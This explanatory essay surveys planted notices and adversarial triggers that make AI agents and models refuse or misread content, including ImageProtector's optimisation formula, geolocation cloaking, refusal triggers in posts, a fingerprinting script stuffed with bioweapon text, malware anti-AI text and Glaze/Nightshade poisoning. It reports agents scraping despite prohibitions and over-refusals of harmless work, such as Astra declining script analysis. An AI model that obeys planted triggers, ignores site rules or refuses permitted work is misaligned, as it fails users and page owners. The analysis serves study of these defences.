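A notice can also warn that using the page might be illegal. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) describes KillBench, a set of tests that includes such a notice. The researchers have since updated the work to cover newer models. They gave web agents, models that carry out tasks on websites, a range of harmful jobs, including collecting personal data. They then put a notice citing computer-misuse laws into the second page each agent opened.

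The legal notice stopped agents immediately in 22.6% of cases on average, excluding runs in which the agent had already refused by itself. The rate was about 73% for GPT-5.2 in the standard set-up and about 3% for Google's Gemma 4. These are best-case rates for a page owner, because the test ensured that the agent read the notice.

The notice also blocked harmless tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of a separate set of these without the notice, but only 1.60% with it. That might suit some owners of personal homepages, who want every AI system to stop, but it would be a serious problem for a doctor's surgery whose patients use an agent to book appointments.

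GPT-5.2's response to the legal notice is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% for closed models, which included the newer GPT-5.4. The tasks differed, and OpenAI may have improved its training between the two versions. But the wording probably explains much of the gap. An order to forget all previous instructions looks like an attack, while a formal notice citing statutes gives a model trained to be cautious a plausible reason to stop.

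An anecdote from a web forum fits this explanation. According to the poster, a coworker wanted to stop visitors from using their browser's Microsoft Copilot button to summarise pages of the company's website that might contain personal or health information. A short notice consistently prevented the summary, but only if it included a warning about legal liability. The poster doesn't say how many times the notice was tested or on which version of Copilot, so the post shows only that the trick worked for someone at some point. The poster also noted that the browser would still send the page's contents to Microsoft.

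### When the terms are on another page

Most websites put their restrictions in separate terms of service, which a model may never see if it opens only the page it needs. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six models by asking them to scrape (automatically collect) the front pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping in their terms or in robots.txt. Given a plain request, five of the models obeyed the prohibition in close to 0% of cases, and Grok obeyed it in 11%.

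With links to the rules available, GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service 82.8% of the time and robots.txt every time, but it refrained from scraping in only 14.2% of cases. In almost 70% of the violations for which models gave a reason, they said that robots.txt seemed to allow scraping, and they disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, they misread the terms as giving permission.

Compliance rose sharply when the user's own message contained the full text of the rules, to 73.9% for GPT-5.2, 75.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The text may have had more effect because it came from the user. A page owner can't arrange this, and few people who want information from a site will paste in its terms first.

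Imperial and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the user tells the agent to ignore the site's rules. This is the closest 2026 equivalent of the insistent user in the earlier experiment, although here the user gives the order at the start. GPT-5.2 then complied with the prohibition in 11.7% of cases, Gemini in 41.6%, Grok in 0.6% and Claude in 99.7%. But Claude also refused 98.5% of requests when the researchers gave the same order for 269 sites with no explicit prohibition. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The user's order to ignore the rules seems to have triggered it, so a site that had never objected to scraping was protected almost as well as one that had forbidden it.

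## Photographs and posts altered so that models decline to analyse them

A notice on a web page doesn't protect a photograph once someone has downloaded it and opened it with a model on their own computer, so the owner has to change the picture itself. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ImageProtector, a program that makes small changes to a photograph so that a model will answer questions about it with a stock refusal.

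The researchers mainly worry about an analyst who collects personal photographs from the web in bulk and uses an open-weight model to extract names, locations and other private details. Vendors can do little to stop this, because nobody monitors or limits a model that runs on the analyst's own computer. But a photograph's owner can download the same model and calculate exactly how each pixel affects its reply.

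### How ImageProtector chooses its changes

A model that accepts images usually has an encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a smaller component that converts those numbers into the form the model uses for text. Changing the pixels changes the numbers, which changes the probability of each token in the reply.

ImageProtector looks for the change δ to a photograph x that solves

max_δ mean_{M,q} p_M(R | x + δ, q), with |δ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel

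Here M is a model the owner is worried about, q is a question an analyst might ask, and R is a refusal. The term p_M(R | x + δ, q) is the probability that the model replies with R when given the altered photograph and the question. The program averages this probability over the models and questions the owner has chosen, and makes the average as high as it can. The limit keeps the change hard to see. Computers usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and ImageProtector may change that number by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range.

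Owners rarely know what an analyst will ask, so the researchers tested three levels of knowledge:

- Exact: the owner knows the question, such as where someone took the photograph.
- Similar: the owner knows the topic, and a language model writes ten versions of a sample question.
- General: the owner knows nothing, and a language model writes fifty questions that might apply to any picture.

The program starts with the unaltered photograph and picks one of ten refusals collected from GPT-4. It takes a few of the questions and works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the refusal more likely. It changes each pixel's value by one small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this with another few questions.

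For general questions and questions similar to those on the list, refusals became less common after about 1,500 rounds. They also became less common when the researchers allowed changes larger than 8. The researchers think that in both cases the changes had become too closely fitted to the questions on the list.

### Results on six models

Shao and colleagues tested six open-weight models on four sets of pictures. Three were general collections of images with questions. The fourth, CelebA, contains celebrities' faces, which the researchers paired with intrusive questions on topics such as income, health and sexual orientation. They drew 100 picture-and-question pairs from each set and asked each question three times. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was a refusal.

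These are the average refusal rates for questions about the picture:

| Model | Exact question known | Similar questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

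The last column probably matters most, since few owners can predict the question. The two newest models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL, refused almost every time when the owner knew the question, but their refusal rates were among the lowest with general questions. All six models are small, with language components of six to eight billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about larger open-weight models.

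Refusal rates somewhat understate how well ImageProtector works on the models it targets. In one set of pictures, which ImageProtector had altered with general questions in mind, LLaVA-1.5 refused 88% of the time and answered only 3% of questions correctly, compared with 92% for unaltered pictures. Most of the replies that weren't refusals were therefore wrong.

With an altered photograph in the conversation, the models also refused unrelated general-knowledge questions 84% to 94% of the time on average, depending on how the owner had prepared the photograph. Anthropic's test string could similarly block the rest of a conversation. The models would also refuse innocent users, such as a blind person who asks for a description of a friend's altered holiday photograph.

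When the researchers repeatedly asked the same question in one conversation, the refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% for photographs prepared with general questions, and by less than five percent for those prepared with exact or similar questions.

Altering each photograph for LLaVA-1.5 took 10.2 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) if the owner knew the exact question the model would be asked, and 45.6 minutes otherwise. At the slower rate, an album of 200 photographs would take one GPU more than six days.

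It is also unclear whether the changes would survive posting. For convenience, the researchers shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a normal phone photograph, though they say the method could work at other sizes. Social media sites often resize and compress photographs, and the researchers did not include either step in the countermeasures they tested.

### Models the owner didn't prepare for

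An owner can alter a photograph to trigger refusals from several models at once. In a test on only ten picture-and-question pairs, one set of changes aimed at LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat produced refusal rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80. The rate was 0.00 on InstructBLIP, which the changes didn't target.

The zero comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It used the same algorithm and reported the same figures for the four models that the two papers share, but for the opposite purpose. The researchers imagined an AI company that publishes altered pictures to sabotage its competitors, whose users would get baffling refusals while the company's own model worked normally. The company would therefore want the changes to have no effect on models it wasn't targeting, and the researchers counted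 near-zero refusal rates on those models as a success. When they targeted only LLaVA-1.5 and asked unrelated questions, Qwen-VL-Chat refused 8% of the time, and MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP 1% each.

Those same numbers show a serious weakness for someone protecting a photograph. The owner has to guess which model the analyst will use, and the analyst can get round the protection by switching to another. Preparing for more models takes more computing and isn't always practical. The 2026 tests with several models left out Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL because those two models needed incompatible software.

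The researchers didn't test closed models, whose parameters are secret. They argue that open-weight models are the greater threat because commercial services limit how fast customers can send requests and are more likely to notice bulk analysis. This is reasonable for an analyst with a million photographs, but a stalker with one photograph would probably upload it to an ordinary chatbot. There is little reason to expect the alterations to work on that chatbot, since they carried over poorly even between open-weight models.

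### Noise, and what it costs the analyst

An analyst who wants to keep using the same model can add light random noise to the picture, which disrupts the pixel changes that trigger refusals. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, this cut refusals from around 90% to nearly zero, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 0.92 to about 0.80.

DiffPure, a program that adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version, involved a similar trade-off. One pass cut refusals to below 20%, with accuracy on unaltered pictures at 0.82. Two passes cut refusals to nearly zero but lowered accuracy to 0.78 and made the model about 13% slower.

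An analyst can run every picture without noise first, then add noise only to those the model refuses. Shao and colleagues conclude from the loss of accuracy that noise is an insufficient answer to ImageProtector, but this would hold if the analyst had to add noise to every picture.

As an illustration, suppose that 1% of a collection is protected, that the model refuses on all of those pictures, and that noise restores an accuracy of 0.80 on them. Overall accuracy is then

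0.99 × 0.92 + 0.01 × 0.80 ≈ 0.919

The analyst loses about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy and has to run 1% of the pictures twice. The 0.80 accuracy for retries is an assumption, because the researchers measured it on unaltered pictures, and a protected picture with added noise might be harder to read. Even if every retry failed, the analyst's overall accuracy would be 0.911. The retry accuracy matters much more to the owner, whose photograph might go from almost complete protection to having a model answer four in five questions about it correctly.

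The analyst's loss would grow if more people used the tool. With half of all photographs protected, the same calculation gives 0.86. A drawback of refusals is that, unlike wrong answers, they reveal to the analyst that the owner may have something to protect.

Owners got their best result when the researchers tried to defeat the protection by training the model further. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on 50 protected pairs to ignore the changes, then tested it on another 50. It still refused about 60% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell considerably. But 50 pairs is a very small training set, and an analyst who made thousands might do better.

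### A refusal in form only

ImageProtector doesn't need the model to have safety training. Shao and colleagues point out that the same method could be used to target any fixed reply. In principle, an owner could make a model describe every holiday photograph as a bowl of fruit. The researchers chose refusals because a refusal makes sense as a reply to almost any question and resembles what models already say.

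They also suggest that refusals were most common for faces because developers train models to be careful with them. If so, the changes would work partly by triggering real safety behaviour. The evidence is fairly weak. Faces had the highest average refusal rate, but with general questions InstructBLIP refused least often on faces, and Phi-4-multimodal refused less often on them than on two of the other three sets.

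Retraining a model to be less cautious therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the effect, and making it more careful about personal data wouldn't necessarily strengthen the effect.

### Photographs that mislead models about location

If an alteration can make a model give any chosen reply, a plausible wrong answer may serve the owner better than a refusal. Several tools mislead models about location in this way, much as cloaking tools such as Glaze mislead them about an artist's style. There is also evidence of how these location tools perform on closed models, which is lacking for ImageProtector.

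In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their program assigns each photograph a false location. It then uses an image generator to partly remake the picture, adjusting it at each step until GeoCLIP, an open model that matches pictures to map coordinates, associates it with the false place. The program never needs access to the commercial models, so it works against them only if a change that fools GeoCLIP also fools them.

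Altering everyday photographs of people in private spaces reduced the share that GPT-5 placed within 1 km of the true location from 19.09% to 2.28%, and the share for Claude Opus 4.5 from 19.39% to 2.28%. But GPT-5 still placed a third of the altered photographs within 25 km and about 95% within 750 km. The changes might hide someone's street, but they do much less to hide the city and almost nothing to hide the country. Altering each photograph took about two minutes on a powerful consumer graphics card.

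GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 already refuse many requests for a photograph's location, so Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to get an answer from them. In more than 94% of the refusals the researchers examined, the model described the clues to the location in detail and withheld only the final coordinates. A person could enter that description into a search engine or another model, so even a real safety refusal may reveal much of the information it is supposed to protect.

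Compression and resizing, which the ImageProtector tests left out, had mixed effects here. In a small subset, the average error grew slightly after both, and the researchers say the protection held. But the share of photographs that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km rose from zero to 10%. That figure matters more to someone worried about revealing their home address. Cleaning the photographs with DiffPure raised the share to 13%, compared with 20% for unprotected photographs cleaned the same way.

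An older tool seems to have lost much of its effect on newer models. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposed small pixel changes to stop models such as GPT-4o from guessing where a photograph was taken. In the 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 placed 17.12% of photographs altered with GeoShield within 1 km of their true location, barely below the 19.39% for unaltered ones. GPT-5 placed 10%, so the tool still had some effect. These figures come from the makers of a competing program, but they fit the warning in *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) that changes optimised for particular models may soon be outdated.

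Shi and colleagues edit the visible clues instead. Their program, GeoShift, picks a false location that looks similar to the real one and edits details such as signs to match it. In one example, a sailing ship in California gets a new name, an Australian flag and a caption placing it in Sydney. Across 525 ordinary photographs, the share that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 25.71% to 3.81%. For GPT-5-mini it fell from 16.95% to 2.48%, and compression did not change that figure.

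These edits hide the city much better than pixel changes do. GPT-5-mini placed only 9.14% of the edited photographs within 25 km of the true location, down from 48.38%. The figure rose to 27.05% when the model was allowed three guesses and any correct one counted. In about two thirds of the failures, the model had detected that the clues were inconsistent. The edits also make the photograph inaccurate. This may be fine for a stranger's profile picture, but friends would notice the wrong flag, and the picture would be useless as a record of the trip.

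### Guessing personal traits from posts

Written posts can reveal as much as photographs. In attribute inference, a model works out traits such as a person's age, location or income from text that may never state them. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues, showed that language models could do this with ordinary online comments. In one invented example from later work, someone mentions being "a bloke in Montreal", and a model infers from "bloke" that the writer is a man. Removing names doesn't prevent this. In an earlier study, GPT-4 still guessed 56% of traits correctly after standard software had masked names, places and similar details.

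Such guesses can be used to identify people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had a model summarise what 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News had revealed about themselves, then gave the summaries to agents that could search the web. The agents correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers chose users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, then removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. People who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to identify.

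Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, try to stop the process at the guessing stage by altering posts before publication. Requests to guess someone's age or income look harmless, so models seldom refuse them unprompted. The researchers want a transformation T of the text that solves

min_T E[ Σ_j ( 1[guess j is right] − λ · 1[the model refuses on j] ) ]

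The sum runs over the traits j, and E averages over users and their posts. Each 1[...] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it isn't. A correct guess adds a point, a wrong guess adds nothing, and a refusal subtracts λ points, where λ is a positive number the designer chooses. The aim is the lowest total, so a refusal is the best outcome, a wrong guess is second, and a correct guess is the worst.

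In practice, Yan and colleagues use separate methods for wrong guesses and refusals, and then combine them.

A method called TRACE removes clues to personal traits from posts. One model's attention weights show which words it relied on most, and a second model predicts the trait and generates step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o then uses both results to rewrite the revealing parts in more general terms. The cycle repeats up to five times, stopping sooner if the second model's confidence in its prediction drops or the text stops changing.

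A method called RPS adds a passage to a post as a refusal trigger, without changing the original text. It replaces random parts of the passage and keeps any replacement that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with the opening words of a refusal. This can take up to 10,000 attempts, but each one takes little compute because the model produces only one or two tokens. The search needs the model's probabilities for those tokens, so the researchers used it only on open-weight models.

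The refusal trigger can fail on models that follow instructions very closely, such as Qwen2.5, which may begin with a refusal and then guess anyway. For that model, the researchers optimised the added passage to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "female" for a man. This cut correct guesses from 57.52% to 10.29%. Having GPT-4o rewrite the text cut them to 18.86% on its own, and combining the two methods cut them to 4.38%.

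### Results for altered posts

The main tests used synthetic comments with known traits, and GPT-4o did the rewriting. The table gives the percentage of traits that each model guessed correctly.

| Model | Original post | Rewritten | Trigger added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.71 | 20.19 | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.19 | 21.33 | 4.38 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.14 | 18.48 | 0 | 0 |
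| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 49.71 | 18.10 | 6.48 | 2.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.62 | 25.14 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 71.24 | 26.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.38 | 23.81 | not tested | not tested |

Rewriting worked on every model in the table, and it needs no access to the analyst's model. On these comments, the new method did better than earlier ones in most comparisons. Yan and colleagues say it beat all the earlier methods they tried, but against GPT-4o, an earlier rewriting method left 25.71% of guesses correct, slightly fewer than the new one. The new method also worked on real Reddit posts, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.57% to 30%. That test was probably small, since all the Reddit percentages would fit a sample of 70 answers.

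The trigger looks far more effective, partly because the table counts every refusal as a failure for the analyst. But an analyst who meets a refusal can still guess at random. When the researchers accounted for such guesses, the success rates on these comments with the trigger alone rose to between 13% and 18%. The rate for Llama 3.1, for example, rose from 0% to 13.48%. The trigger still protects much better than nothing and somewhat better than rewriting alone.

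How much the trigger adds depends on the trait. For Llama 2 13B, rewriting cut correct guesses about location from 73.61% to 6.94% and about place of birth from 83.75% to 15%, so a trigger could add little. Rewriting left accuracy on gender at 52.83%, which is close to chance because the model had only two options. The researchers argue that only refusals can protect traits with so few possible values, but an analyst who gets a refusal can still guess at random and be right about as often. The case for the trigger is stronger for income, where the model chose between five bands. Rewriting cut its accuracy only from 51.25% to 41.25%, while the trigger cut it to 3.62%.

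A trigger optimised on three Llama models also worked on two newer ones from the same family. The researchers didn't test any trigger on GPT or Gemini models, which people are more likely to use to quickly profile a stranger.

### What the changes do to a post

A rewritten post loses some of what made it worth reading. In the James Bond example, the films become "famous movies" and the bloke in Montreal becomes a person in a city. The model then wrongly guesses that the writer is a woman, so the protection worked. But if the post was a reply in a discussion about Bond, it is now mostly off topic.

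The researchers had a language model score the rewritten posts for meaning, readability and invented details. GPT-4o's versions scored 86.65 out of 100, compared with 88.29 for the earlier method. With GPT-3.5, the weaker model, the scores were 80.83 and 91.66, so the additional privacy made the text noticeably worse.

Posts with a trigger scored about 98, but on a different test, which measured only how close the altered post was in meaning to the original, not how readable it was. A high score is almost guaranteed because the altered post still contains the full original text. The published example of a trigger is a conspicuous line of broken words and code fragments. Most people would be reluctant to put that under every comment they write, and forum moderators might well take it for spam. Parts of the line still read as an instruction to apologise. The search starts from a fragment that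 a person wrote, so the trigger may work partly as an ordinary planted instruction, like the notices on homepages, and only partly through optimisation.

A conspicuous trigger is also easy to remove. In tests, cutting up to 64 characters from the end of each post raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 1.71% to 27.43%, though Llama 3.1's stayed below 1%. An owner can avoid this by putting the trigger at the start or in the middle, where it worked about as well. An analyst can also have GPT-4o remove anything odd before the guessing begins, which is harder to counter. That raised accuracy to 23.62% for Llama 2 7B and 33.90% for Llama 3.1, roughly half the rate for unprotected posts.

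As with photographs, the analyst needs to clean only the posts that produce a refusal. Rewriting a post to remove personal details avoids this weakness, because cleaning can't restore details that the published post doesn't contain.

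## A tracking script written so that AI systems refuse to read it

Companies that collect data about other people can plant refusal triggers too. In October 2026, a researcher who posts as veritas reported on a script that identifies website visitors' browsers. The script was full of alarming, unrelated text, apparently meant to stop AI systems from analysing the code.

Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, describe browser fingerprinting as a covert way to identify web users by combining details that their browsers reveal about their systems. In one common method, a script draws text and shapes that the visitor never sees, then reads back the pixels. These vary slightly with the browser, graphics driver and hardware, so they help to tell one computer from another.

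Websites traditionally track visitors with cookies, small files that visitors can delete, but a fingerprint leaves nothing on the computer to delete. Georgetown Law (2026) points out that the usual consent banners and browser settings date from a time when tracking depended on something stored on the user's device. Someone who wants to know what a fingerprinting script collects may have to read its code or find somebody who has.

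### How veritas found it

veritas (2026), in *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, wasn't looking for refusal triggers. The aim was to see which fingerprinting scripts popular websites use. An automated browser visited 10,000 sites from a published ranking and recorded when a page's code drew a picture and read back the pixels. Some pages do this for harmless reasons, so veritas filtered the results by looking for other signs of fingerprinting, such as code that checks whether a program is controlling the browser.

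A collage of the results shows 1,033 pictures, grouped by the company whose script drew them. One picture reminded veritas of an album cover by the band Tame Impala, and veritas traced it to a script on servicepipe.tech. Because veritas found the script by accident, the discovery doesn't show how many other tracking scripts contain refusal triggers.

Developers often obfuscate fingerprinting scripts, rewriting the code so that it still works but is hard for a person to follow. AI models can help reverse this faster. veritas, who has plenty of experience doing it by hand, expected an ordinary obfuscated file but soon came across references to poisons and suicide. Other planted text covered subjects that most AI developers train their models to be careful with, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and illegal drugs. The script also mentioned a political subject that Chinese developers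 censor.

veritas concluded that the author wanted to trigger as many safeguards as possible. This is hard to dispute, since none of the text helps to identify a browser. It could conceivably be a programmer's joke, but the choice of subjects suggests that somebody had thought about both American and Chinese models.

Part of the script also looks like malware. It opens files in which programmers often keep passwords, and contains a command to download another program. This code would run only outside a visitor's browser, such as on a server, and only if someone had switched on a particular setting. In the code veritas published, the script does nothing with the contents of the files it opens, and the download address belongs to a range reserved for private networks. So this part is probably a decoy as well, perhaps meant to trigger AI systems' safeguards against cybercrime, and it would be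 unfair to call the script malware on this evidence.

### Who made the script

The script's address shows only that someone with control of servicepipe.tech published it. The domain name matches that of Servicepipe, a Russian company. CNews' *Servicepipe упростила доступ к своим продуктам для защиты от ботов и DDoS-атак* (2026) describes the company as a developer of traffic-control products that protect websites from bots and DDoS attacks, in which floods of traffic knock a site offline. Such a company could use a fingerprinting script to distinguish human visitors from programs, so it is reasonable to guess that the script is part of Servicepipe's bot protection.

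It is less clear who wrote the planted text. Servicepipe's own programmers may have written it, or the company may have run its code through another firm's obfuscation tool that adds such text automatically. If a tool added it, the same text would probably appear in other companies' scripts, and Servicepipe might not have paid much attention to it.

It is also unclear whether anyone uses this script to follow people from site to site, because the script doesn't show what a company does with the fingerprint on its own servers. A company could use the same fingerprint to block bots or to track people.

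Neither Servicepipe nor OpenAI, whose model refused to analyse the script, appears to have responded publicly.

### The test on three systems

veritas gave the script to Astra, from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and explained that the alarming content looked like an attempt to prevent analysis by AI. Astra refused anyway, citing safety risks around biological research. veritas then tried OpenAI's Daybreak Blue setting and got the same result. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, received the same prompt and did what veritas asked.

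The Daybreak Blue result looks worst for OpenAI, because the company offers that setting for this kind of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, Blue lets approved security workers use general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive tasks, including malware analysis. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, so veritas had presumably passed those checks and still couldn't get help with a script that runs in ordinary people's browsers.

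But Blue may change less than its description suggests. In OpenAI's August figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, complied with 1.5% of a set of security requests in the standard setting and 2.0% with Blue. The requests must have been unusually sensitive, or Blue would be useless for the work OpenAI recommends it for. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through the separate Daybreak Red setting, completed 95%, so it would have been a more informative model to try.

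Blue adapts the safeguards for security work, but Astra gave biology as its reason for refusing. If OpenAI handles the two subjects separately, as Anthropic does with its refusal categories, relaxing the rules on cyberattacks wouldn't necessarily affect a refusal about biological weapons. Planting text on several dangerous subjects may therefore help an author, because an analyst with permission to work on one of them can still get a refusal over another.

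It is less clear why the explanation didn't help. If a safety classifier stopped the reply, it may have reacted to the biological content and given little weight to what veritas said about it. If the model itself refused, it may have done so because it couldn't check the user's motives, and someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could also claim that the dangerous part of a file was fake. But this was almost certainly an over-refusal, because veritas was asking what some code did, and a correct answer would have described a fingerprinting script and some decoys without any dangerous biology.

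The test has only one reported result per system, so it can show that a refusal is possible but gives very little evidence of how often it happens. If Astra refused this request only one time in five, veritas would still have had a 20% chance of getting a refusal on the first attempt. GLM-5.3 might refuse half the time and have complied on this occasion by chance. The first two results also aren't fully independent, because Blue probably used the same underlying model or a closely related one.

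The test also had no control, so a refusal might have come from the obfuscation, the code that resembles malware, or the request to undo someone's protection. A better version would have given each system the script with and without the planted text, perhaps twenty times each. Still, the planted text probably did cause Astra's refusal, because its stated reason involved biological research, which normally has nothing to do with a fingerprinting script.

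GLM-5.3's compliance is a little surprising, since the script's author seems to have prepared for Chinese models. Some Chinese AI services apply political filters outside the model, so the result may depend on how veritas accessed the model. Or the model may have treated the text as irrelevant.

The trigger hindered veritas very little. An experienced analyst, veritas noticed the planted text by eye, guessed its purpose before asking any model about it, and switched to another system when Astra refused. The trigger would have been a bigger obstacle for someone who had access only to OpenAI's models or who couldn't read code. It could also disrupt an automated tool that checks thousands of scripts with one model, unless the tool's developer had planned for refusals.

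### Hiding the code from the people it tracks

Aphyr and the owners of personal homepages used refusal triggers to keep AI systems away from their own material. The fingerprinting script uses them to prevent analysis of a company's code, which collects information about other people. The script runs on the visitor's computer and gathers information about that computer, so a visitor who asks an AI assistant what the script does isn't prying into anyone's private life.

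The operator does have a legitimate reason to keep the script secret. Bot protection works less well once bot makers know what it checks, because they can program their bots to pass. Bot makers can use AI to analyse the script just as privacy researchers can, and more of them are probably trying. Companies obfuscated their scripts for this reason long before language models could read them, and few people would object to a ticket shop using such a script to stop bots from buying up all the tickets.

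A refusal trigger affects everyone who asks an AI system about the script, whatever their purpose. Firefox and other browsers protect their users partly through lists of addresses known to serve fingerprinting scripts, and somebody has to identify a script before its address can be listed. If the trigger slows that work, the script can collect fingerprints for longer. The trigger could even affect the company's own customers. A website's developer might ask an AI coding agent to check all the outside scripts on the site, and the agent could stop at this one. As with Anthropic's test string, the text might then remain in the agent's saved context and block unrelated work.

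An analyst who submits this script to an AI company also takes some risk, because the file is full of references to biological weapons and suicide. An automated system might treat the submission as attempted misuse and count it against the analyst's account, although veritas does not report this happening.

A company can use this method more easily than a private person can. Most people would be embarrassed if visitors found text about biological weapons on their homepage, but hardly anyone reads the code of a tracking script. Few bloggers would test their text on each new model, whereas a company can pay someone to do this and can replace the script on all its customers' sites at once.

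A model would have difficulty treating the personal homepage and the tracking script differently based on the trigger alone, since both could contain the same trigger text. It would also have to consider whose data is at stake and who is asking. Anyone who wants AI developers to respect triggers planted on private homepages should therefore expect companies to use them too, unless developers find a way to make that distinction.

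In July 2026, the blogger Dan Q suggested in *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* that people who worry about how AI uses their work might copy a trick from malware writers and include alarming material so that models refuse to read it. Dan Q expected this to fail on models without the usual restrictions, and perhaps on others once they became better at understanding context. Both limits would also apply to the fingerprinting script, and GLM-5.3 may already be an example of the second limit.

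### Malicious software

Criminals have been planting content to disrupt AI analysis since at least early 2025. ESET found that some of it is meant to make a scanner refuse, as in the attack on a target in Ukraine, while other examples are meant to obtain a false report that a file is safe or to overwhelm the model with text. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 samples from four malware families for the security company Cisco Talos. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, a figure that includes other kinds of interference as well as refusals. Weaker techniques did worse. Criminals still have reason to try a method that takes almost no effort to add and works about a third of the time, and this gives AI vendors a strong reason to disable triggers regardless of who else relies on them. Fetterman advises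 defenders to keep using AI but to build their tools so that a model treats the text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

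## Glaze, Nightshade and other cloaking and poisoning tools

A refusal trigger works only if a model stops. Cloaking and poisoning tools change what the model extracts from the material without stopping it. Cloaking makes small changes, which humans barely notice, that cause a model to misperceive a work or a person. Poisoning alters material so that it damages or misleads a model or system that takes it in. Many of these tools target training, where refusal triggers have essentially no effect.

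### Changes to pictures

The best-known tools come from Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago. Fawkes, released in 2020, is the one most directly about personal data. A person runs their photographs through it before posting them. The changes make a face recognition model extract features that resemble someone else's, so a recognition system built from those photographs learns the wrong features for that person. It should then fail to match them in an ordinary photograph. In the original tests, the stronger of two versions of the changes defeated commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ every time.

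Glaze applies a similar idea to an artist's style. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can train an image generator further on a small collection of that artist's work. According to *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), a survey of such tools, Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, then looks for a small change that makes the original resemble that copy to a model. In simplified form, it solves

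min_δ D( F(x + δ), F(x_T) ), with LPIPS(x, x + δ) ≤ p

Here x is the artwork, δ is the change and x_T is the copy in the other style. F turns a picture into the features a model uses, and D measures the distance between two sets of features. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and p is the largest difference the artist will accept.

The original paper, *Glaze* (2023), includes a test on a new painting by the artist Karla Ortiz. Glaze protected the painting from a method that can imitate a style from a single picture. But a mimic can still use art that was online before Glaze existed. Similarly, people who start cloaking their photographs after years of posting them leave the earlier ones unprotected.

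Nightshade affects more people. It alters a picture so that a person still sees what the caption describes, but the features a model learns from it belong to something else. A generator trained on enough dog pictures altered to have the features of cats will start to produce cats when a user asks for dogs. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator.

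*Nightshade* (2023) presents its tool as a deterrent that makes it costly for AI companies to ignore requests not to use someone's work, and suggests that Disney could apply it to pictures of Cinderella. The tool would do little for a private person worried mainly about a model learning their face, because it damages the model's ability to depict a general subject such as dogs.

### Removing the changes

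People who publish a cloaked picture can't update the protection on copies that others have already collected, and collectors can keep those copies and wait for a model that defeats it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) showed that this was a serious problem for Fawkes, because a newer recognition model could recognize faces despite changes designed for an older one. The Glaze paper also acknowledges that its protection may not last.

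The original tests of Glaze found that smoothing the pixels didn't remove its protection. Other researchers later had more success by adding noise and enlarging the picture, or by using DiffPure, the cleaning program that also weakened ImageProtector's altered photographs. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal program trained on pictures from that version, and its developers call the results promising. An artist can run new work through the latest Glaze, but this doesn't protect copies that other people have already downloaded.

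LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, is a more general threat. It learns the patterns that protection tools leave in pictures, and its developers reported that it recognised Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the steps. LightShed suppresses what the picture shows so that the added pattern stands out, produces an estimate of that pattern (δ̂), and subtracts it:

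x_clean = x − δ̂

If the estimate were perfect, the result would be the original picture.

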